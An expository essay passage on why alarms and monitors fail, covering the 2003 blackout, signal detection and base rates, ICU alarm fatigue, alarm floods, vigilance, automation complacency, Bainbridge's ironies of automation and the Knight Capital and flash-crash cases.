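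The Midwest operator had a separate program for estimating the condition of the grid, but it too was not working. Someone had turned off its automatic five-minute updates to fix a problem and had not turned them back on. *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the inquiry: "Thinking the system had been successfully restored, the analyst went to lunch."

The North American Electric Reliability Council, which sets the industry's standards, denied in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that "the alarm processor failed" was a cause, and attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. This seems right about who should have prevented it, since FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees. But the failed alarm still mattered to what the operators knew.

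NERC could have made its objection stronger by saying that working alarms might not have been enough. An alarm shows that a line has gone out. A grid is dangerous when it could not survive the loss of *another* line, and an operator can find that out only by calculating where the power would go if that line failed. The first cause that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed under FirstEnergy's inadequate awareness of its situation was that the company did not use an effective tool for this calculation. So even when the alarm program worked, it gave the operators only part of the information they needed.

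Since 2018, a North American standard, NERC's TOP-010-1(i), has required control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm program fails. According to the explanation published with the standard, a stall in the alarm program should not also disable the monitor.

### Monitors watching monitors

A monitor for the alarm program can also fail without anyone noticing. Adding a second monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second, still leaves the last one unchecked. A monitor that sounds only when it detects trouble is silent both when all is well and when it has stopped working.

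This *regress of monitors* rules out a perfect guarantee, but it need not be a serious problem in practice. Suppose an alarm is not working 1 per cent of the time, and neither is the monitor that checks it. If their failures are independent, both are out of action at once only 0.01 per cent of the time. A third, similar device would reduce this to 0.0001 per cent. A few monitors can therefore be enough, provided that their failures are independent.

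Failures of paired devices often aren't independent. If each device is dead 1 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are dead 0.01 per cent of the time. If one in ten failures disables both together, shared causes alone raise that to about 0.1 per cent, ten times as often. Air France 447 had three speed probes, and they all met the same ice. When FirstEnergy's main alarm server failed at 14:41, its work moved automatically to a backup, including the alarm program, which had already stalled and did not recover. The backup failed 13 minutes later.

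Agreement between instruments can mislead for the same reason. On the A330, guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappear when the measured speeds disagree and return when two of them match. BEA points out that two matching speeds may both be too low. It also thought that disappearing and returning made the bars more credible, since a pilot would naturally assume that if they disappear when they are unreliable, they must be reliable when they return.

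It matters even more whether the alarm tends to fail when there is danger. Imagine a machine that is dangerous on 1 day in 100, with an alarm that is dead on 1 day in 100 and never sounds falsely. If the two are unrelated, a silent day is dangerous with a probability of about

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. If the alarm is dead on exactly the dangerous days, it never sounds, and a silent day is dangerous with a probability of 1 in 100. The silence then tells the operator nothing, although the alarm is in working order 99 per cent of the time. A maintenance record that listed only how often the alarm had failed would look the same in both cases. The stall warning on Air France 447 came close to the second, at least in a deep stall.

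A better way to limit the regress is to use a *heartbeat*, a signal that a device sends at regular intervals for as long as it is working. If the device fails, the signal stops, and the operator or another device can detect that it is missing. With a heartbeat every minute and an alert after three missed beats, FirstEnergy's operators could have known by about 14:17 that their alarms had stopped working, some 48 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. Two devices can also monitor each other's heartbeat, so that a failure goes unnoticed only if both fail at nearly the same time, for instance in a power cut.

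A heartbeat signal shows only that the part of the system producing it is running. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the start-up checks found all the expected processes running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. Nobody asked the control room whether alarms were coming through. The computer was executing the alarm program, but the program was still frozen and produced no alarms. A heartbeat from the server would not have revealed the failure either.

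A more demanding test is to feed in a fake fault from time to time and check that the alarm reaches the operator's desk. This checks the whole chain from the sensor data to the screen, but it doesn't cover the time between tests or the kinds of fault that no one has thought to fake.

A heartbeat also doesn't help when an instrument works properly but measures the wrong thing. The valve light at Three Mile Island correctly showed whether the power was on, and a second light on the same circuit would have shown the same thing. An independent channel is more useful when it measures something physically different, such as the temperature of the pipe behind the valve. The table compares what each kind of check could have revealed.

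| Indicator | Type of fault | Heartbeat | Duplicate of the same kind | Different measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve light | Substitute measure | No help, since the light worked | No help, since both would show the command | Temperature or flow in the pipe behind the valve |
| Pressurizer level | Substitute measure | No help, since the gauge worked | No help, since both would show the same high level | Pressure and temperature together |
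| Stall warning | Limited range of validity | Useful only if it stopped when the angle became invalid | No help, since the same airflow affected all the probes | Pitch, ground speed and rate of descent together |
| FirstEnergy's alarm program | Silent failure | Useful if it came from the alarm processing itself | No help, since the fault moved to the backup | Telephone calls from neighbouring control rooms |

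Even with everything in the last column, someone has to decide which measurement to believe when two disagree. Three Mile Island's operators already had most of it. They believed the high water level, which suggested too much coolant, over the falling pressure and a hot pipe, which suggested a leak.

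## How far an alarm can be believed

The operators at Three Mile Island discounted the hot pipe because they were used to it being hot. People who hear many alarms routinely make this kind of judgment, and they are often right. An alarm is a test for danger, much like a blood test for a disease. How far a positive result can be believed depends on how often the test is wrong and how common the danger is.

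*Signal detection theory*, which grew out of work on radar, is the standard way to analyse such tests. Its categories include misses, false alarms and *hits*, which are dangers for which the alarm sounds. The *hit rate* is the fraction of dangerous occasions on which the alarm sounds, and the *false alarm rate* is the fraction of safe occasions on which it does.

A detector's readings vary around one average on safe occasions and a higher average on dangerous ones. Its *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If the two sets of readings overlap, no alarm setting separates them perfectly. As with the two-degree gauge, a lower setting means fewer misses but more false alarms, and only a more sensitive detector can reduce both at once.

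### Why most alarms can be false

A detector may catch 99 per cent of dangers and sound on only 1 per cent of safe checks, yet almost all its alarms will be false if only one check in 10,000 involves danger. A million checks would then include about 100 dangers, of which the detector would catch 99. It would also sound on 1 per cent of the 999,900 safe checks, giving 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be true.

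The *base rate* is how often danger occurs, whether or not the detector raises an alarm. Here it is so low that even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Catching all 100 dangers would barely change the share of alarms that are true, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about half.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this reasoning to cars. Engineers had already built sensitive warning systems with low false alarm rates. But Parasuraman and colleagues argued that only a small proportion of the alarms would be followed by a real collision, because collisions are so rare.

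People also use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of *alarms* that are false, which causes some confusion. In the example, the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, but 99 per cent of the alarms are false.

### Where to set the alarm

An alarm that is nearly always false may still have the right setting. For a given reading *x*, sounding the alarm is better than staying silent when

P(danger | *x*) × cost of a miss > P(safe | *x*) × cost of a false alarm.

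By Bayes's theorem, the odds of danger after a reading equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the reading is in danger than in safety. Substituting this in and rearranging, the alarm should sound when

likelihood ratio > (P(safe) / P(danger)) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

When the machine is dangerous at one check in 10,000, the first fraction is 9,999. If a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the two fractions cancel, and the alarm should sound at any reading that is more probable when the machine is dangerous than when it is safe. If both kinds of reading follow bell curves of the same width, this rule gives the detector in the example. The table shows the best settings for that detector when misses are less bad.

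| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Dangers caught | False alarms per million checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times as much | 99% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 times as much | 91% | 460 | 17% |
| The same | 64% | 8 | 88% |

The formula ignores timing. It assumes that a hit results in no loss, but an alarm that comes too late to prevent the harm is no better than a miss. An earlier collision warning gives the driver longer to respond but is more likely to prove unnecessary, as Jones points out in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*. The formula also requires a figure for the probability of danger, which is a guess if the accident has never happened.

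Most seriously, the formula leaves out the possibility that the operator fails to act on an alarm. *Control systems*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 1 in 10 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action when called on, and 1 in 100 as the best achievable. In the example, the detector and a typical operator would together stop 89 dangers in 100. The detector would miss one of the remaining 11, and the operator would fail to respond correctly to the other ten.

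A more sensitive alarm can prevent fewer dangers if its false alarms make people stop responding. Suppose the operator ignores half of the alarms at the setting that catches 99 per cent of dangers, but only a tenth at the setting that catches 91 per cent. The operator then stops about 50 dangers in 100 at the first setting and about 82 at the second. So the designer can't choose the best setting without knowing how people react to false alarms.

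### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have the best records of how often alarms are false. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. Most only put a message on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed, about one every eight minutes.

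Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using signals that included some not shown on the bedside screen. They found that 88.8 per cent were false. A patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm.

A single patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the recording channels, produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45 per cent, which makes the overall figure look less representative. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80 per cent of the rest were false too.

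Many of the true alarms required no action either. The monitors gave 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, and 334 of these came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment. Those 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died.

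The nurse scientists examined only occasions when an alarm had sounded, so their figures give the share of alarms that were false but not the number of dangers the monitors missed. A hospital that raised its alarm settings after reading them could not tell from the study how many more emergencies it would miss.

### Alarm floods

In industrial plants, one fault can also set off dozens of alarms that are all true. An explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994 made this problem widely known. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the explosion. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and the displays gave no overview of the process. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists both failings and says the excessive number of alarms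 made the operators' response less effective. It also lists attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

In 1999 EEMUA, an association of equipment users, published guidance that an operator should get less than one alarm every ten minutes on average in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, describe a check on the second figure. Researchers who watched videos of operators in simulator training estimated that dealing with an alarm took about 49 seconds. If people can be busy for at most 80 per cent of the time, each alarm needs about a minute, so ten alarms are about as many as an operator can handle in ten minutes.

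Few plants kept within that limit. Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third met the target for normal running. Only two came close to the target for upsets, and those two may not have had a serious upset during the recording period. Twenty-four consoles had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies tended to supply data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

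HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in September 1998. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them. During one incident there were 8,500 alarms, in a 12-hour shift according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. One operator spending a minute on each would have needed about 142 hours.

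The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines an *alarm flood* as a period in which alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The guidance suggests a target of less than 1 per cent of the time in alarm flood.

### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

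Drew and colleagues describe the death in 2010 of a patient on a monitor at a well-known American hospital. Alarms for a low heart rate had sounded several times before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that *alarm fatigue*, in which staff become desensitised to alarms, had contributed to the death.

The size of the effect is much less certain. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes in its introduction that there is no good evidence on exactly how alarm fatigue depends on the number of alarms, and no agreement on how to measure it. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024. Those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence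 against the effect, since a survey of that size could easily miss a real difference, and a questionnaire doesn't show whether nurses answer alarms.

The strongest evidence that people can cope with false alarms comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 automatic warnings that two aircraft were on course to come too close. Overall, 45 per cent were false, and the rate at individual control centres ranged from 28 to 58 per cent. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Those controllers did leave more alerts unanswered, but the additional unanswered alerts were apparently false. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reached the same conclusion from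 497 alerts at five facilities.

The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, and they had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. An operator with an independent view of the danger can ignore false alarms with little risk, but one who depends on the alarm can't easily tell which ones to ignore. In support of this reading, the study found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the system more yet were less likely to comply with its alerts.

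The result may also not extend to systems with more false alarms. Even at the worst centre, fewer than three in five alerts were false, compared with almost nine in ten of the alarms judged in San Francisco. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* describes a more extreme case, a West African system that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. Even if the controllers had answered both true alerts promptly, they could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be ignoring up to 78 per cent of true alerts in the long run. The effect is therefore hardest to measure where one would most expect it, because so few of the alerts are true.

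Counting unanswered alerts doesn't show how far an alarm can be believed either. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for American aircraft in cruise were nuisances, along with 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings. But they based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so they might have counted a true alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

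Wickens and colleagues accept that researchers have found that false alarms cause people to ignore alarms in health care and in the monitoring of machines. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) cites work from 1985 showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. False alarms probably do make people miss true ones in some jobs, but not inevitably, and being able to check for themselves seems to help people a lot.

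### Ranking, grading and combining alarms

A common remedy is to rank alarms by importance. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that about 80 per cent be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. Ranking helps an operator decide which alarms to check first when many sound at once. But the rank usually reflects how serious the problem would be if the alarm were true, and has little to do with how likely the alarm is to be true. Of the six heart rhythms whose alarms the nurse scientists judged, the San Francisco hospital gave three its top rank, signalled by continual beeping. About 82 per cent of the alarms for those three rhythms were false.

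A *likelihood display* grades alarms by how probable the danger is. The detector in the example could give an ordinary alarm at the setting in the first row of the table and an urgent one at the setting in the last row. A million checks would then produce about 72 urgent alarms, of which 64 would be true. Another 35 dangers would set off only ordinary alarms, but there would be some 10,000 of those, and only about 1 in 280 would be true. An operator who learned to answer only the urgent alarms would usually be right to ignore the rest, but would miss more than a third of the dangers.

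Combining sensors can remove a larger share of false alarms than of true ones. If two detectors like the one in the example fail independently, and the alarm sounds only when both detect danger, it catches 98 dangers in 100 and about half of its alarms are true. As with backup monitors, shared causes undo much of the gain. If one in ten of each detector's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the other, only about 8 per cent of the combined system's alarms are true.

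The hospital data suggest that alarms could be more reliable. The monitors recorded seven views of the heart's electrical activity but normally displayed only two. Using the seven views alone, Drew and colleagues could tell whether 94 per cent of the alarms were true or false. In 8 of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, six views appeared to show the lethal rhythm and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. But Drew and colleagues were reviewing recordings at leisure, so their results show that the monitors recorded the necessary information, not that a new alarm program would have used it safely.

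Some remedies are much simpler. One patient's heart was beating 130 to 135 times a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130. This and a persistent irregular rhythm set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit for that patient. In the cardiac unit, 91 per cent of alarms for one sign of poor blood supply to the heart lasted less than a minute, but the sign counts as evidence only if it lasts at least a minute. Delaying the alarm by a minute would have removed these, but staff would have learned about the real ones a minute later.

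### What an alarm entitles an operator to believe

For a simple alarm that is either on or off, the rule for updating the odds is

odds of danger after the alarm = odds before × (hit rate / false alarm rate).

How far an operator should believe an alarm depends on how likely danger was before it sounded. An alarm from the detector in the example multiplies the odds of danger by 99. On an ordinary day, with danger in one check in 10,000, an alarm raises the probability of danger to about 1 per cent. If other signs of trouble have already raised the probability to 1 in 10, the same alarm raises it to 92 per cent.

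The operator can multiply the odds by 99 again for a second alarm only if it is independent of the first. In an alarm flood, most alarms follow from the same few faults, so a hundred of them may be hardly better evidence than three. Silence divides the odds by 99, provided the alarm is working.

The operator rarely knows all these numbers equally well. He can learn the false alarm rate by running the machine on safe days. To learn the hit rate, he needs cases of danger confirmed by other means, and for a rare accident he has only tests or a model. His estimate of the base rate of such an accident is often little better than a guess.

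An operator may still know enough to act on an alarm that is right only one time in a hundred. He has too little evidence to believe that the machine is dangerous, but he is justified in stopping it if an accident would be more than about a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

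## Whether a person watching the machine notices and acts in time

An operator with good instruments, and good reason to believe them, can still be too slow. He has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and then carry the response out. Start a clock when the machine crosses its danger threshold. Let *D*, *U* and *A* be the times he takes to detect, understand and act, and let *H* be the time until the harm is irreversible. He is in time only if

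*D* + *U* + *A* < *H*.

This is the earlier condition *k* + *s* < *h* with the moment of learning divided into noticing and understanding. The division matters because the step that takes the most time varies between accidents. At Three Mile Island the operators knew almost at once that something was wrong, and closing the block valve was easy once somebody decided to. They spent nearly all of the 2 hours and 22 minutes understanding the problem, so a louder alarm would have saved them no time. *D* is negative if a warning comes before the crossing.

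Operators can often act too late even when their average response time is short enough. Suppose harm comes after 10 minutes and each of the three steps takes 3 minutes on average, for a total of 9. If the times vary independently and follow an exponential distribution (many short times and a few very long ones), the total exceeds 10 minutes in about 35 per cent of cases.

### Watching for something rare

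During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed blips on their screens more often the longer they had been on watch. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth began experiments that he published in 1948.

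Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the main test. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move in a circle over a plain white surface. It moved the same distance every second, except that it skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements. Participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

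After the first half-hour, participants missed more of the skips and did no better for the rest of the watch. A break restored their performance completely. Mackworth telephoned one group after an hour to encourage them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. A second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone, made no difference to another group, even though he had told them to expect more signals when the aircraft entered the zone.

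The National Academies put the decline in detection at about 10 per cent after half an hour, with a slower fall afterwards, though Shalev calls the decline drastic. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85 per cent to 75 per cent in one laboratory, and from around 70 per cent to slightly above 50 in the other two. Participants were still detecting more than half the signals at the end, but they had been missing many from the start.

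An operator in a control room might do better or worse. Serious faults occur far less often than 30 times an hour, and people detect rare signals less well than common ones. But a gauge that has passed its limit usually stays there, and people notice lasting signals more easily than brief ones such as a skipped step. Half an hour is also not a fixed limit on human attention. The National Academies also describe experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals in which detection hardly declined over several hours, though participants still missed some signals.

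Psychologists disagree about why observers miss more signals the longer they watch. In signal detection theory, a tiring observer may become less sensitive to signals or stricter about what he reports. Two experimental papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions on this, and *The vigilance decrement* traces the dispute from there. The observer may also stop looking for a while. Someone who daydreams for ten minutes produces neither hits nor false alarms, which is statistically hard to distinguish from a mixture of lower sensitivity and stricter reporting.

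Observers who become stricter may be behaving sensibly. A person who has learned that signals are rare should demand more evidence before reporting one, just as a designer should set an alarm's threshold higher when danger is less likely. This becomes a problem when an operator has never seen a serious fault and so has learned to expect none.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

Many operators watch a machine that detects most faults by itself, so they have to step in only when it misses one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people notice the missed faults. Over four half-hour sessions, forty participants steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the gauges. For some participants the system always caught the same share of faults, either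 high or low, while for others its reliability changed every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the faults the system missed than those with changing reliability.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what seems to be one of these experiments. In each ten-minute block, a pointer drifted from its normal position 16 times. At high reliability the system corrected 14 of these faults and left 2 for the participant, and at low reliability it corrected 9 and left 7. Participants had ten seconds to notice each fault left to them. Those whose system changed in reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of these faults, while those whose system had constant reliability continued to catch a low proportion. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched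 the automatic system off. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not do as well as the other group.

Whether the constant reliability was high or low made no significant difference. Trust in a good machine can't explain this, because a person whose system misses 7 faults in 16 has plenty of reason to keep checking. The participants seem to have grown used to a predictable machine, whether or not it was good. But with only 24 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

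The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, while still requiring them to catch the system's failures. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. This kind of over-trust therefore seems to depend on having other tasks. That is little reassurance, since an operator who has nothing else to do for hours is in the position of Mackworth's participants.

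Even the better system in the experiment failed twice every ten minutes, which would be unacceptable in a power station. The 1992 report suggests that over-trust could still be a problem when automation is more than 99 per cent reliable. This is plausible, because the operator would see even fewer failures, but the experiment did not test it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, finds that experts as well as beginners can trust automation too much, and that simple practice does not cure this. It also covers *automation bias*, in which people using an imperfect decision aid miss what it does not flag or follow its wrong advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias either, and it affects teams as well as individuals. Operators can therefore err by trusting their machines too much, as well as by dismissing true alarms after many false ones.

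### Bainbridge's argument

These experiments concern people who could have noticed the failure if they had looked. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that looking is often not enough. Designers tend to think of the operator as unreliable, she wrote, so they automate whatever they can and leave him the tasks that they can't think how to automate. He must check that the machine is working and take over if it isn't. Her argument about checking runs:

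1. Designers use a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person.
2. If the rules for a decision can be fully specified, a computer applies them more quickly than a person can, takes more into account and uses more exact criteria.
3. So the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly.
4. He can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.
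5. But if the computer has the job because human judgement is inadequate, the operator's judgement of what is acceptable is inadequate too.
6. So he has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Her argument about taking over is separate:

1. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.
2. Skill fades without use, and it takes time to build up a picture of what the machine is doing.
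3. Automation removes the daily use and the picture.
4. So the operator is least prepared when the task is hardest.

Bainbridge had some evidence for the second argument. Experienced plant operators make few adjustments and bring the process smoothly to a new level, whereas inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. She also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would lack them.

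The argument about checking does not apply to every machine. Designers often automate a job because a machine does it more cheaply or because it is boring to do by hand, and then the operator's judgement may be adequate. The fifth step also fails when a bad decision is easier to recognise than a good one is to find. A railway controller who could never calculate the best timetable can still see that a timetable sends two trains onto the same track. The step holds when a machine's mistakes look as good to the operator as its successes. The program's blunder against Nealey, for example, looked to Samuel like a good move.

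The third step depends on speed. Bainbridge acknowledged that designers could help by making the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Makers who bought the computer for its speed may not want to do this. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by a software practitioner, applies her paper to office work in which AI agents act and a person is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. The essay is an opinion piece, but the first three steps clearly fit someone who uses an agent because it writes code faster than he can read it.

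Automation can also hide a fault from an operator who is paying attention. Suppose a tank supplies 60 litres of water a minute, and an automatic pump that can deliver up to 100 litres a minute keeps the level constant. A leak opens and grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. The pump speeds up to match it, so the level stays constant for 40 minutes. Then the pump reaches its maximum and the level falls faster and faster. Someone working the pump by hand would have noticed that he kept having to turn it up. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes like this, and that they fail obviously instead of gradually.

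### Displays, practice and shared control

Bainbridge rightly objected that showing operators the correct value of each quantity beside the actual one is a poor way to detect faults. Operators won't watch a screen that almost never shows a fault, and a computer that can calculate the correct values can also do the comparing. But once an alarm has made the operator look, a good display can greatly shorten the time he needs to understand what he sees. The margin-to-boiling display that followed Three Mile Island has this use.

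Practice is a fairly direct remedy for fading skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that was impossible. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the best automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience. Enough practice may also help people keep watch. The National Academies cite an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed stable throughout a watch.

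Under shared control, the person and the machine take turns. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues includes an experiment on this with 24 young adults. They did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one automated for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They repeated this four times, while a comparison group had no automation. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, and they were not significantly worse when they returned to manual control.

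This is encouraging, but ten minutes is hardly long enough for a skill to fade. The participants also did not supervise the automated tasks very well. The experimenters had put small errors into these tasks, and participants afterwards reported 50 per cent of the errors in steering, 40 per cent in watching the gauges and only 25 per cent in managing the fuel. They may have noticed others and forgotten them.

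Bainbridge found mixed evidence on whether computers help operators. In one pair of experiments, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, computer help made the results worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Sharing control probably helps most when the person would otherwise have too much to do.

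In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse. They extend Bainbridge's idea by applying the term to the four solutions engineers rely on most: training, procedures, design and automation. The experiments above don't support this as a general rule, since changing the reliability of the automation made people more watchful. But the experiments don't show that the problem has gone away, and *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review that borrows Bainbridge's title, still proposed research on the issues she raised.

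These remedies can't help much if the harm comes within seconds. Bainbridge thought a person could shut a process down if it could safely run for several minutes while he worked out what was happening. For failures that take only a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

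### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a computer at the American stockbroker Knight Capital sent faulty orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The account below follows the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

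Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused the signal for switching Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. On that server the signal still started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when the customer's order was filled.

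From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the order system and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first arrived about 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30 and the harm began. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. According to the SEC, a procedure for monitoring such messages could have prevented the disaster. That may be right, but whether a reader would have recognized their importance depends partly on how many harmless ones arrived on ordinary days.

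When the market opened, 212 parent orders set off more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion short.

Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in one account. The program they were watching had no automatic alerts, and its figures ran late when trading was heavy. It also didn't display account limits, so staff had to remember them. This account's limit was $2 million. If the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions had built up in it at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone to read the number and react.

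Staff spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the problem. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these had come from. Technicians searched for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The new code was a plausible suspect because the trouble had started on the day it came into use. But Power Peg was still on those servers too, and further orders then set it off there as well.

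Knight's technicians had to understand the fault to repair it, but the firm could have disconnected the system as soon as anyone saw that its orders were wrong. The SEC found that staff needed clear guidance on when to do this. Suppose the firm had had a rule to disconnect whenever an unexplained position passed $100 million. If the position had grown at an even rate, it would have passed that limit after about 40 seconds. Even if someone had then taken two minutes to disconnect the system, the unwanted positions would have reached only about $400 million, or 6 per cent of the actual figure.

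An operator can act without diagnosing the fault only if the same action is safe whatever the fault is. Disconnecting a broker from the market inconveniences its customers and may cost it money, but it stops the faulty orders. Pilots in flight have no equivalent action, and neither did the operators at Three Mile Island. Their reactor had already shut down when the accident began, and they had to know whether it had too much water or too little before they could do anything useful.

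### When the machine stops itself

An automatic limit would have acted faster than Knight's staff could have under any rule. An interlock works without anyone having to notice the danger and act in time, but its designer must have known what to guard against, as with the boiler's relief valve.

An interlock seems to have helped end the crash of 6 May 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28 an interlock at the futures exchange CME halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased, more buyers came in and the price began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause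 did not work by stopping the original seller.

The regulators' report, excerpted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), explains that a pause gives traders time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset. This pause lasted five seconds, which can't have given many people time to reconsider. Drum (2010) remarked in *What caused flash crash* that such events no longer even happen at human speeds. The official explanation, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), appeared almost five months after the crash. The price had been under heavy pressure for 13 minutes and turned within moments of the halt. A single case can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but this one is good evidence that an interlock can stop a danger before anyone understands it.

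But the safeguard covered only one contract, and FOW places the start of a second crisis at about the same time. Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. The new rule halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Someone had to decide that a price swing was the danger and that 10 per cent was the limit.

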